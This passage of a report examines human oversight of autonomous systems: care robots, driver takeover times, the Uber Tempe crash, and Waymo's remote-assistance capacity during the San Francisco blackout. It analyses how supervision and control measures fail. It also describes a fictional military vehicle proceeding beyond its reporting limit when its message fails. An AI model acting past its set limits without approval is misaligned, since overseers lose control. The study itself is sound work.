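| Moral operating domain | Written rules cover person, time, reading and last dose | The robot will carry a pen to anyone whose request the operator approves |
| Compatible pictures | The nurse knows what the robot has checked and what it cannot detect | The operator thinks the robot has checked the record, and the software treats approval as that check |
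| Ability and authority | The nurse has the facts, the training and the power to overrule | The operator has the power to refuse but lacks the facts and the time |
| Links to human decisions | The log names who set each rule and who overruled it | The log shows an approval but not who chose the ten-second limit |

The design that passes is also the more autonomous one on a routine morning. People control it through rules they set beforehand and through a nurse who steps in when the rules don't fit. It will keep passing only if nurses record the doses they give and come when the robot calls. If a nurse gives a dose and forgets to record it, the robot may bring a second one without anyone being alerted, so the home would have to test for this kind of failure.

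### How to measure it, and whose reasons count

Staged trials can measure tracking only in the situations their designers thought to include. Tracking is harder to measure in ordinary use, as one attempt with drivers shows. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which the driver must still supervise. They searched for passages where words about braking, accelerating or lanes appeared near words about safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

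In all 37 passages about feeling unsafe, the car's behavior had not tracked the driver's reasons, but the same was true in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe. One of those drivers felt safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. People's sense of safety is therefore a poor measure of tracking. The result for the unsafe passages is also less informative than it looks, because a driver who complains about the braking has more or less said that the car did something unwanted. The interviews also covered only the drivers' reasons, although those of other road users, such as cyclists, matter too.

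Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but they leave open whose. They accept that if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is to blame. Similarly, a care home that programmed its robot to ration insulin to save money could meet both of their conditions for meaningful human control. Such control makes it possible to hold somebody responsible for using a system for a bad purpose, but it doesn't prevent that use.

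Well-meaning people can disagree about the insulin. A resident who has managed her diabetes for forty years may not want a robot to question her, but the nurse has a duty to prevent an overdose. The rules in the first design favour the nurse and the doctor. Andrada notes that cultures may understand self-reliance differently or care more about other values, so a rule that suits one home may offend people in another. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend interviews and workshops to find out which reasons matter to the people affected. Someone with authority over the home would still have to rank those reasons and defend the ranking to the resident.

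### Control or command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, military researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them so that a person can control them. In war, an enemy may jam the radio link, and waiting for a person can lose the advantage of speed. They would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to carry out the mission. They credit the term to an earlier paper by Devitt, who modelled it on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

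They explain the idea with a fictional rescue. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, picks one of three routes it proposes, and tells it to put concealment before speed. It must report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. Slowing down to raise less dust adds 2 to 3 percent, so the vehicle goes ahead. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour. The commander approves the detour after the vehicle has started it.

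Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose, but the 5 percent limit had no effect in the one situation where it mattered. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous it is to wait. A badly wounded soldier may die if the vehicle stops. For a resident, waiting for a nurse is usually safer than taking a second dose of insulin, so a care robot that loses its connection should keep the cabinet locked.

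Their objection also depends on defining control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which is narrower than tracking and tracing. The insulin robot with rules already works much as they recommend, since people set its purpose and limits and it handles the routine deliveries. A disagreement about responsibility remains. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of people always leads to the decision to deploy a machine, so somebody is always responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that the chain isn't enough if nobody in it both understands the machine and accepts having to answer for it. Diplomats have also moved away from the original term, and the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

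### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law puts more weight on the individual overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
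- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which psychologists call automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These abilities largely match the second and third properties. The remote operator in the insulin example could refuse a request but could not spot a double dose, so that design would probably fail Article 14 too. But the article doesn't include a tracking condition. A nurse might understand a robot thoroughly and have a working stop button, while the robot kept handing out wrong doses whenever she was busy elsewhere. A robot with excellent built-in limits and no overseer might satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but would have difficulty satisfying Article 14.

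The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety certification. The later date would apply to a care robot that counts as a medical device needing such certification. Until then, a care home that wants its nurses to have these powers will have to write them into the purchase contract.

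## Can a human supervisor take over in time?

Being able to stop a robot helps a nurse only if she notices the problem and acts before the robot does damage. Most measurements of how quickly people do this come from drivers supervising software that steers and brakes their car. These measurements cover one person watching one machine, which is easier than watching several because the supervisor doesn't have to divide her attention.

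### The ironies of automation

The basic difficulty predates these cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants where computers now ran processes that operators used to run by hand. Engineers had automated the parts they knew how to automate and left the operators the rest, which in practice meant watching the computer and taking over when something went wrong.

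Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after months of watching, an experienced operator can become an inexperienced one. That operator then has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

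To take over, a supervisor also needs to know what the machine is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act suddenly has no time to do this and will decide on very little information.

The supervisor must also pay attention. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

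All of these problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. A supervisor who has to rescue a robot once a year instead of every hour has neither regular practice nor a good reason to watch it. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation of operators would not have.

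### What takeover times measure

Suppose software is driving a car at 50 km/h towards a lorry that has broken down in its lane. The human driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand that the lorry is not moving, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then do it.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. The measurement therefore starts after the car has detected the problem and ends before the braking takes effect. In a silent failure the car makes no request, so the driver also needs time to notice the problem.

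At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 14 metres every second:

| Measurement | Seconds | Metres at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average for real cars from four manufacturers | 1.14 | 16 |
| Average across published studies | 2.72 | 38 |
| A takeover of three seconds | 3 | 42 |
| Slowest average in any of those studies | 19.79 | 275 |
| Warning times that researchers recommend | 5 to 15 | 69 to 208 |

A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would need roughly 52 metres to stop, including about 14 metres of hard braking on a dry road.

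Average takeover times understate the risk, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. In one experiment without any emergency, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. A warning that allowed only for the average would be too short for the slowest drivers.

Much of the variation in takeover time probably comes from how long people need to understand the situation and decide what to do. Some experiments found that people get their hands and feet into position in about the same time whatever the situation. But in another experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, where they had more to work out.

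Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. They looked closely at 2,031 in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the software switched off. Their main measure was the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of these takeovers, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. About a quarter of the conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

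The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse. They often took over because the gap was shrinking, and brakes need time to work. But a supervisor who has regained control may still be heading for a crash, so a test that stops timing at the first touch of the brake underestimates how long a safe takeover takes.

The recordings can't show how often supervision fails, because they include only takeovers that happened. A driver who never looked up would not appear in them. They do hint at silent failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which a car was closing fast on the vehicle ahead. In about 30 percent of them, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but was missing from the car's own data, or appeared there late or incorrectly. The cause could be a sensor, the tracking software or the recording.

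### A silent failure in every trial

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged silent failures in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the study that applied the four properties of meaningful human control to driving. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. Each drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of country road nine times, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. The speed was fixed at 50 km/h and there were no working pedals, so participants could avoid a crash only by steering.

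Participants steered by themselves on the first run. On the other eight, software steered with them in one of two ways, with four runs of each in random order. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel all the time, and the car followed the combined force. Under traded control, the software steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel. It then handed over the steering completely, and began to take over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

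In every automated run, the software gave no warning and steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him. The car would hit him unless the driver stepped in. The experiment included 192 of these planned failures.

Drivers reacted faster with shared steering than with traded control, and the time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer. They also intervened more often and used less force. George and colleagues compare the two methods in standardised units, so the gain in reaction time can't be converted into metres of road. They also timed reactions slightly differently, starting when the driver steered against the software in shared steering and when the software yielded in traded control, which could account for some of the difference.

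After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these ratings and the way people drove, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions (a slope of −0.34). The software followed a path recorded in advance, without interpreting the driver's intentions, so a car can seem to understand its driver just because it steers gently.

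Contrary to their prediction, George and colleagues also found that drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control over the car. They suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. Whatever the reason, a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that they can take over in time. The same caution applies to the Tesla drivers who, in interviews analysed by Suryana and colleagues, felt safe because they could override the car.

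George and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for a way of measuring control, and say the results should not be generalised to drivers in general. The participants were few, young and mostly from a university, nobody was in real danger, and both steering methods were simple versions without the warnings a commercial car might give. The study also provides little evidence about vigilance. Participants knew the software could fail, and it failed on every run. Each run lasted only about 103 seconds, so nobody had time to get bored, and the experiment mainly tested how people respond when they already expect a failure.

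### The crash in Tempe

A safety driver in a test car, by contrast, can go hours without seeing a serious error. The most detailed account of one who did not intervene is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation into a death in Tempe, Arizona.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h) when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency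 only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. To avoid sudden stops for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

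The driver streamed a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Full braking had to begin within 1.9 seconds of the car coming out of a bend to prevent the collision. Someone already watching the road could have braked in time, but a driver who needed the average 2.72 seconds from that point would have been too late to stop.

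About 19 minutes earlier, the same driver had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the software was switching itself off. If an alert had sounded when the software first detected the pedestrian, the same reaction time would have left 2.6 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for her to react. But nothing would have triggered the earlier alert, because at that point the software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path.

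The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The driver was watching a video, which is more than a lapse of attention, and a more disciplined driver might have prevented the death. But the NTSB also described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully once it seems reliable. It cited evidence of complacency in air traffic control, plane crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and research showing that people detect fewer failures when a system rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control.

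The problem extends beyond experimental cars. The NTSB also found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both crashes involved level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout.

### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to monitor the supervisor. Uber had a camera pointing at its driver, but managers told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the videos. The 26.5-second glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash, so a camera linked to a live alarm could have warned the driver or her manager in time. The NTSB later recommended that regulators check whether test plans include adequate monitoring of operators' engagement.

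Such cameras track where a driver is looking, which Liang and colleagues describe as a strong predictor of a slow response, though they class the evidence as "emerging". The cameras can also fail in poor light or when their view is blocked, and predicting a slow response does not necessarily prevent a crash. A camera would detect somebody watching a video, but it could miss a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. Similarly, the operators Bainbridge described filled in their logs without noticing the numbers.

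Shared steering makes it harder for drivers to stop paying attention, because they never stop driving. The Delft results favour it over traded control, at least for young people who are expecting a failure. But drivers who must keep steering benefit less from the automation, and the method doesn't transfer directly to a hospital robot, which has no steering wheel.

Researchers have studied announced handovers more. Experiments most often give a distracted driver 7 seconds' warning, although one of the early studies found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them after that long. Liang and colleagues used a sample of the recommendations in their review to calculate that researchers wanted about 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They propose adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation, but the car would have to predict the driver's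 takeover time, and the size of the extra margin needs more testing. Giving every driver a very long warning is risky because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

A warning also can't come before the car has detected the problem. At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 metres in 7 seconds, but the longest-range radar on Uber's car reached 180 metres. At that speed, a car with the same range would detect a broken-down lorry or a pedestrian too late to give the driver 7 seconds' warning. This limit matters little when the car is approaching the end of its mapped area, because the software can use the map to warn the driver well ahead. In a silent failure, the driver gets no warning at any speed.

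Regular practice would address the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. The same could work for remote operators of robots. She warned against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Practice doesn't prevent inattention, though. The safety driver in Tempe was inattentive despite having completed a three-week course and later refresher classes.

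### When a watching person is a real safeguard

A supervisor is a safeguard when waiting does little harm. A hospital robot that meets a bed in the corridor can stop and call somebody, and it hardly matters whether that person takes 3 seconds or 20 to respond. A car about to leave its permitted area can also wait for its driver if it gives an early warning and can slow down by itself when nobody responds. Supervisors who check only every few minutes can still catch slow, visible faults, such as a delivery robot heading for the wrong building.

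Sudden hazards are different, because even a slow robot may not stop in time. A robot moving at walking pace, about 1 metre per second, travels 3 metres during a three-second takeover. A supervisor could stop it before it reached a patient at the far end of a room, but not before it hit one who stepped out a metre in front of it. On the road, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 42 metres during the same takeover, before it starts to brake. For hazards like these, a supervisor who has to wait for an alert is a safeguard in name only. A supervisor who is already watching may take over in time, but few people can stay that attentive for a whole shift.

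Supervisors cannot see some faults, however closely they watch. The remote operator who approved insulin without seeing the medication record could not have spotted a double dose by watching the screen. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and worried that good automation instead hides a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control it.

Early in a trial, the robot makes frequent mistakes, and its supervisor is alert and well practised. As mistakes become rarer, the supervisor becomes less likely to catch the next one, but the company may still assume the same level of protection. It would be safer to test supervisors throughout the trial with unexpected faults, in a simulator or on a closed course, and to judge them by their slowest responses and the faults they miss.

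The Volvo in the Tempe crash had a better safeguard than its human supervisor. It came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched this off while its own software was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

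## How many robots can one person oversee?

A person who has to watch one car for hours often reacts too late, and no one could watch forty at once. Waymo and several of its competitors therefore use remote assistance instead of constant supervision. Most requests for help take little time, so one person can serve many cars unless too many need help at the same time.

### What Waymo told Senator Markey

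In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. According to Waymo's reply to Markey (2026), a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to a pool of agents, and an available agent with the right certification takes it. The agent may just check whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the agent answers, and that it can reject the agent's advice.

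A robot that can reject a remote operator's advice can still follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

Waymo's agents cannot steer its cars. Only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped car off a fast road, by prompting it to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, and by February 2026 the team had done this only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. During this teleoperation, one person can attend to only one car.

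About 70 Waymo agents are on duty worldwide at any time, including the American team. On the day of the letter, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the fleet at 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent. The number of moving cars per agent is presumably lower, because some cars will be charging or parked. Waymo keeps the ratio it uses confidential.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get human help, but Waymo's totals allow a rough upper limit for its cars. They drive about 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents could give at most 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably far lower, since cars would be kept waiting if agents were never idle. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well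 the cars drive, because they send some requests when they could proceed anyway. That may be right, but outsiders need the number to check whether Waymo has enough staff.

### The arithmetic of fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can oversee without leaving any waiting. Suppose each robot runs unaided for 30 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. After helping the first robot, the person has 30 minutes before it needs help again. That is enough time to help 60 others, so the person can look after 61 robots in all:

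fan-out = (time a robot runs unaided ÷ time one request takes) + 1

The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Time a robot runs unaided | Time one request takes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 61 |
| 5 hours | 30 seconds | 601 |

The time counted for each request has to include the time the person takes to understand the scene. If the person spends 30 seconds working out what the camera shows and another 30 seconds answering, the fan-out drops from 61 to 31.

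Fan-out measures workload, not safety. A company can raise it by making the robot more capable, but also by making it less ready to send requests. Silent failures don't lower fan-out, because they produce no requests.

The figure of 61 also assumes that each request arrives just as the person finishes the previous one. Real requests are irregular, so a person working alone with 61 robots would often have several waiting. Sharing the work among many agents largely solves this. Suppose all 3,000 Waymo cars were on the road, each running for 30 minutes between 30-second requests. On average, 49 of them would need an agent at any moment. If the cars needed help independently of one another, all 70 agents would be busy for less than 1 percent of new requests. So 43 cars per agent could be quite comfortable on an ordinary day.

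### A thousand requests at once

The assumption that cars request help independently fails in a blackout, flood or earthquake, because a single event affects every car in the area. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, even though the same agents could easily have handled those cars an hour earlier.

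The 30 seconds and the 1,000 requests are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that all 70 agents are free and certified for the task, and that no new requests arrive. The queue would be shorter if cars resolved some of the questions themselves, and longer if questions were harder, requests also came from other cities, or cars needed help again a few streets later.

A company could plan for the surge by setting a limit on how long a car may wait. California's regulator counts a stop of two minutes or more as a "stoppage event" if the car can't proceed without outside help. An agent can answer four 30-second requests in two minutes. With a two-minute limit, each agent can serve only four cars if they all need help at once, compared with 61 if their requests are perfectly spaced.

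### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

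Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual volume. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at junctions until they got a response. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

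Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve a car at least 63 times.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the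 road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo lacked more than remote assistants, as its hotline and the crews who collect stranded cars were also overloaded. Tow companies received a flurry of requests, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. One operator complained in the article that finding a stuck Waymo can take up to an hour because the company doesn't share the car's exact location. Responding to the cars faster would not have fixed either problem directly, but it would have left fewer cars to report and collect.

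How much of the gridlock the backlog caused is unclear. Waymo accepts that the backlog contributed, but points out that some of the 1,593 stops were behind other traffic or in congested merges. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says its records can't fully separate the effects of these incidents from those of the outage. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

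A worst-case calculation suggests how the waits could have grown so long. It assumes that all 829 cars were in the area together, needed confirmation at every dark signal and drove for three minutes between signals. If 70 agents were on duty, as in February, and did nothing else, they could answer each car about once every six minutes. Each car would then spend roughly three minutes at every signal for as long as the power was out. In reality, the cars needed confirmation only some of the time, so the average was probably shorter.

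The order in which agents answer requests may also matter. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, but he calls his explanation of the traffic jams during the blackout speculation.

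The waits did so much harm because the cars were standing in traffic. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they lose their connection, but in the blackout many of them seem to have stayed connected while waiting for a late answer. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3 instead of level 4, because it has not reached a safe state by itself.

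### The Fourth of July gridlock

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars blocked roads near the Golden Gate Bridge. The scene resembled the blackout, but this time the reported causes were traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, which left around a dozen Waymos with nowhere to go, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Some sat so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*) that unplanned closures had contributed to the congestion and that its roadside team had helped clear the cars.

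In a letter described in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor blamed the company more directly, attributing much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and to gaps in state oversight. He also cited reports that the manual overrides that let police and firefighters move a car had not worked as designed. But the city's transport agency also apologised for failures that night, after queues for buses reached half a mile.

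None of these accounts mentions a backlog of requests to remote staff. There may have been one, but the reported evidence points elsewhere:

| Possible cause | December 20, 2025 | July 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers from remote staff | Waymo confirms a backlog from about 5 p.m. | Not reported |
| Traffic and closures | Dark signals jammed the streets, and some stops were ordinary traffic | Crowds, heavy traffic and unplanned closures |
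| Flat batteries | Not reported | Several cars, after a long time in traffic |
| Slow removal of stuck cars | Hotline calls on hold, at least 63 retrievals | Towing needed, and overrides reportedly failed |

Doubling the number of agents would have shortened the queue in December, but in July it would have done little for a car with a flat battery or a closed road ahead. Extra agents would also help with a hazard only if the car recognised it. On the same July evening, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove into a junction where a large firework was burning and tipped the firework over, and an empty Waymo caught fire after driving into another firework.

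### Letting the cars decide more alone

After the blackout, Waymo changed its cars so they would need less help. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, giving the cars more context so they send fewer confirmation requests. Waymo says this lets them cross dark junctions "more decisively". It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and says it is adapting them to the current size of its fleet. It also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

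In effect, Waymo is giving up some human control in exchange for cars that keep moving. This is attractive because it works quickly. If nine out of ten cars no longer needed confirmation, 1,000 requests would shrink to 100, which 70 agents could answer within a minute. Waymo would need 500 agents to answer all 1,000 that quickly, about seven times as many as it has on duty.

People still have some control, but someone who marks a region makes one decision for hundreds of cars, where agents used to decide separately at each junction. That person can't see what is happening at a particular junction. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats one of these as an ordinary four-way stop might drive against an officer's signal. A car might also mistake a working light for a dark one when its view is blocked, and a regional blackout alert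 would make that mistake more likely.

Whether the checks are worth keeping depends on how often agents prevented an unsafe crossing. If they had stopped one crossing in every 1,000, removing the checks would have led to about seven unsafe crossings among the 7,000 on December 20. If agents almost never disagreed with the car, or were wrong as often as they were right, the checks did little except delay traffic. Waymo logs every interaction between agents and cars, so it should be able to work this out, but it has not published the answer. Without it, nobody outside the company can judge whether the change made the cars safer as well as faster.

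### More staff, fewer cars, or a better plan

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants robotaxi operators to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. At a March 2026 hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood also called for a workforce that can expand in an emergency. Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

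Agents who worked only during blackouts would be expensive and out of practice when one came. Calling in trained staff from other duties would be cheaper, but they would have to start within minutes. Under the same assumptions as before, answering 829 simultaneous requests within two minutes would take about 207 agents. Requests had been climbing for 55 minutes before Waymo suspended its service, so reserve staff who took half an hour to start could still have helped.

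Capping the fleet avoids the problem of finding staff. With 70 agents and a two-minute limit, no more than 280 cars could be in a place where one event might stop them all. A permanent cap that low would take most of the cars out of service every day to protect against a rare event. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, uses a more flexible cap. It told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars when necessary.

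A flexible limit has to take effect early. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. on December 20, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not remove cars already on the streets. Waymo told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. It had also relied on the power company's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. A rule agreed in advance, such as no new trips once a certain number of traffic signals in an area have failed, would at least keep the decision from depending on managers' optimism.

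San Francisco's agencies favour emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that operators test with the city, some of them in exercises on the road. One exercise could cover all the weaknesses that the blackout and July 4 exposed in agents, hotline, tow trucks, batteries and overrides. It would have to be realistic, because a drill announced a month ahead, with every agent at a desk, would measure the company at its best. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also warns that robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals will be harder to clear, because police and firefighters can't move them without towing.

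Reducing unnecessary requests still makes sense if the logs show that the checks weren't preventing harm. But the blackout update deals with only one cause of a surge, and the next surge may have another. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when a storm left several cars stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Information about traffic light outages doesn't help a car facing deep water. Spare staff, an early limit on the number of cars and a rehearsed way of clearing stuck cars would help in either emergency.

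## Which limits can be built into the robot itself?

Reserve staff who start within half an hour can shorten a queue of waiting cars, but they can't help when a robot is about to hit somebody. Protection against that has to be built into the machine. Some simple protections work even if the robot has completely misunderstood its task. Engineers can cap a hospital robot's speed so that it stops sooner, and cap the force of its arm so that it does less damage if it hits someone. They can draw a boundary on its map that keeps it away from the stairs. A sensor in the arm can stop it from lifting a load that is too heavy.

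An emergency stop button also works regardless of what the software is doing, but it helps only if somebody can reach it and stopping is the right response. A stop button would have done little for the nurse whom Moxi wedged into the corner of a lift, because she needed the robot to move away.

A robot can also refuse tasks outside its operating domain. This is easy to build when the robot only has to check a fact, such as whether an address is on its map, but much harder when it has to judge whether a request is dangerous.

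### A verified backup behind an unverified controller

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The plane fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, reacted quickly and ordered him three times by radio to recover, but had no other way to intervene. During the third call, software on the F-16 detected that the plane was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

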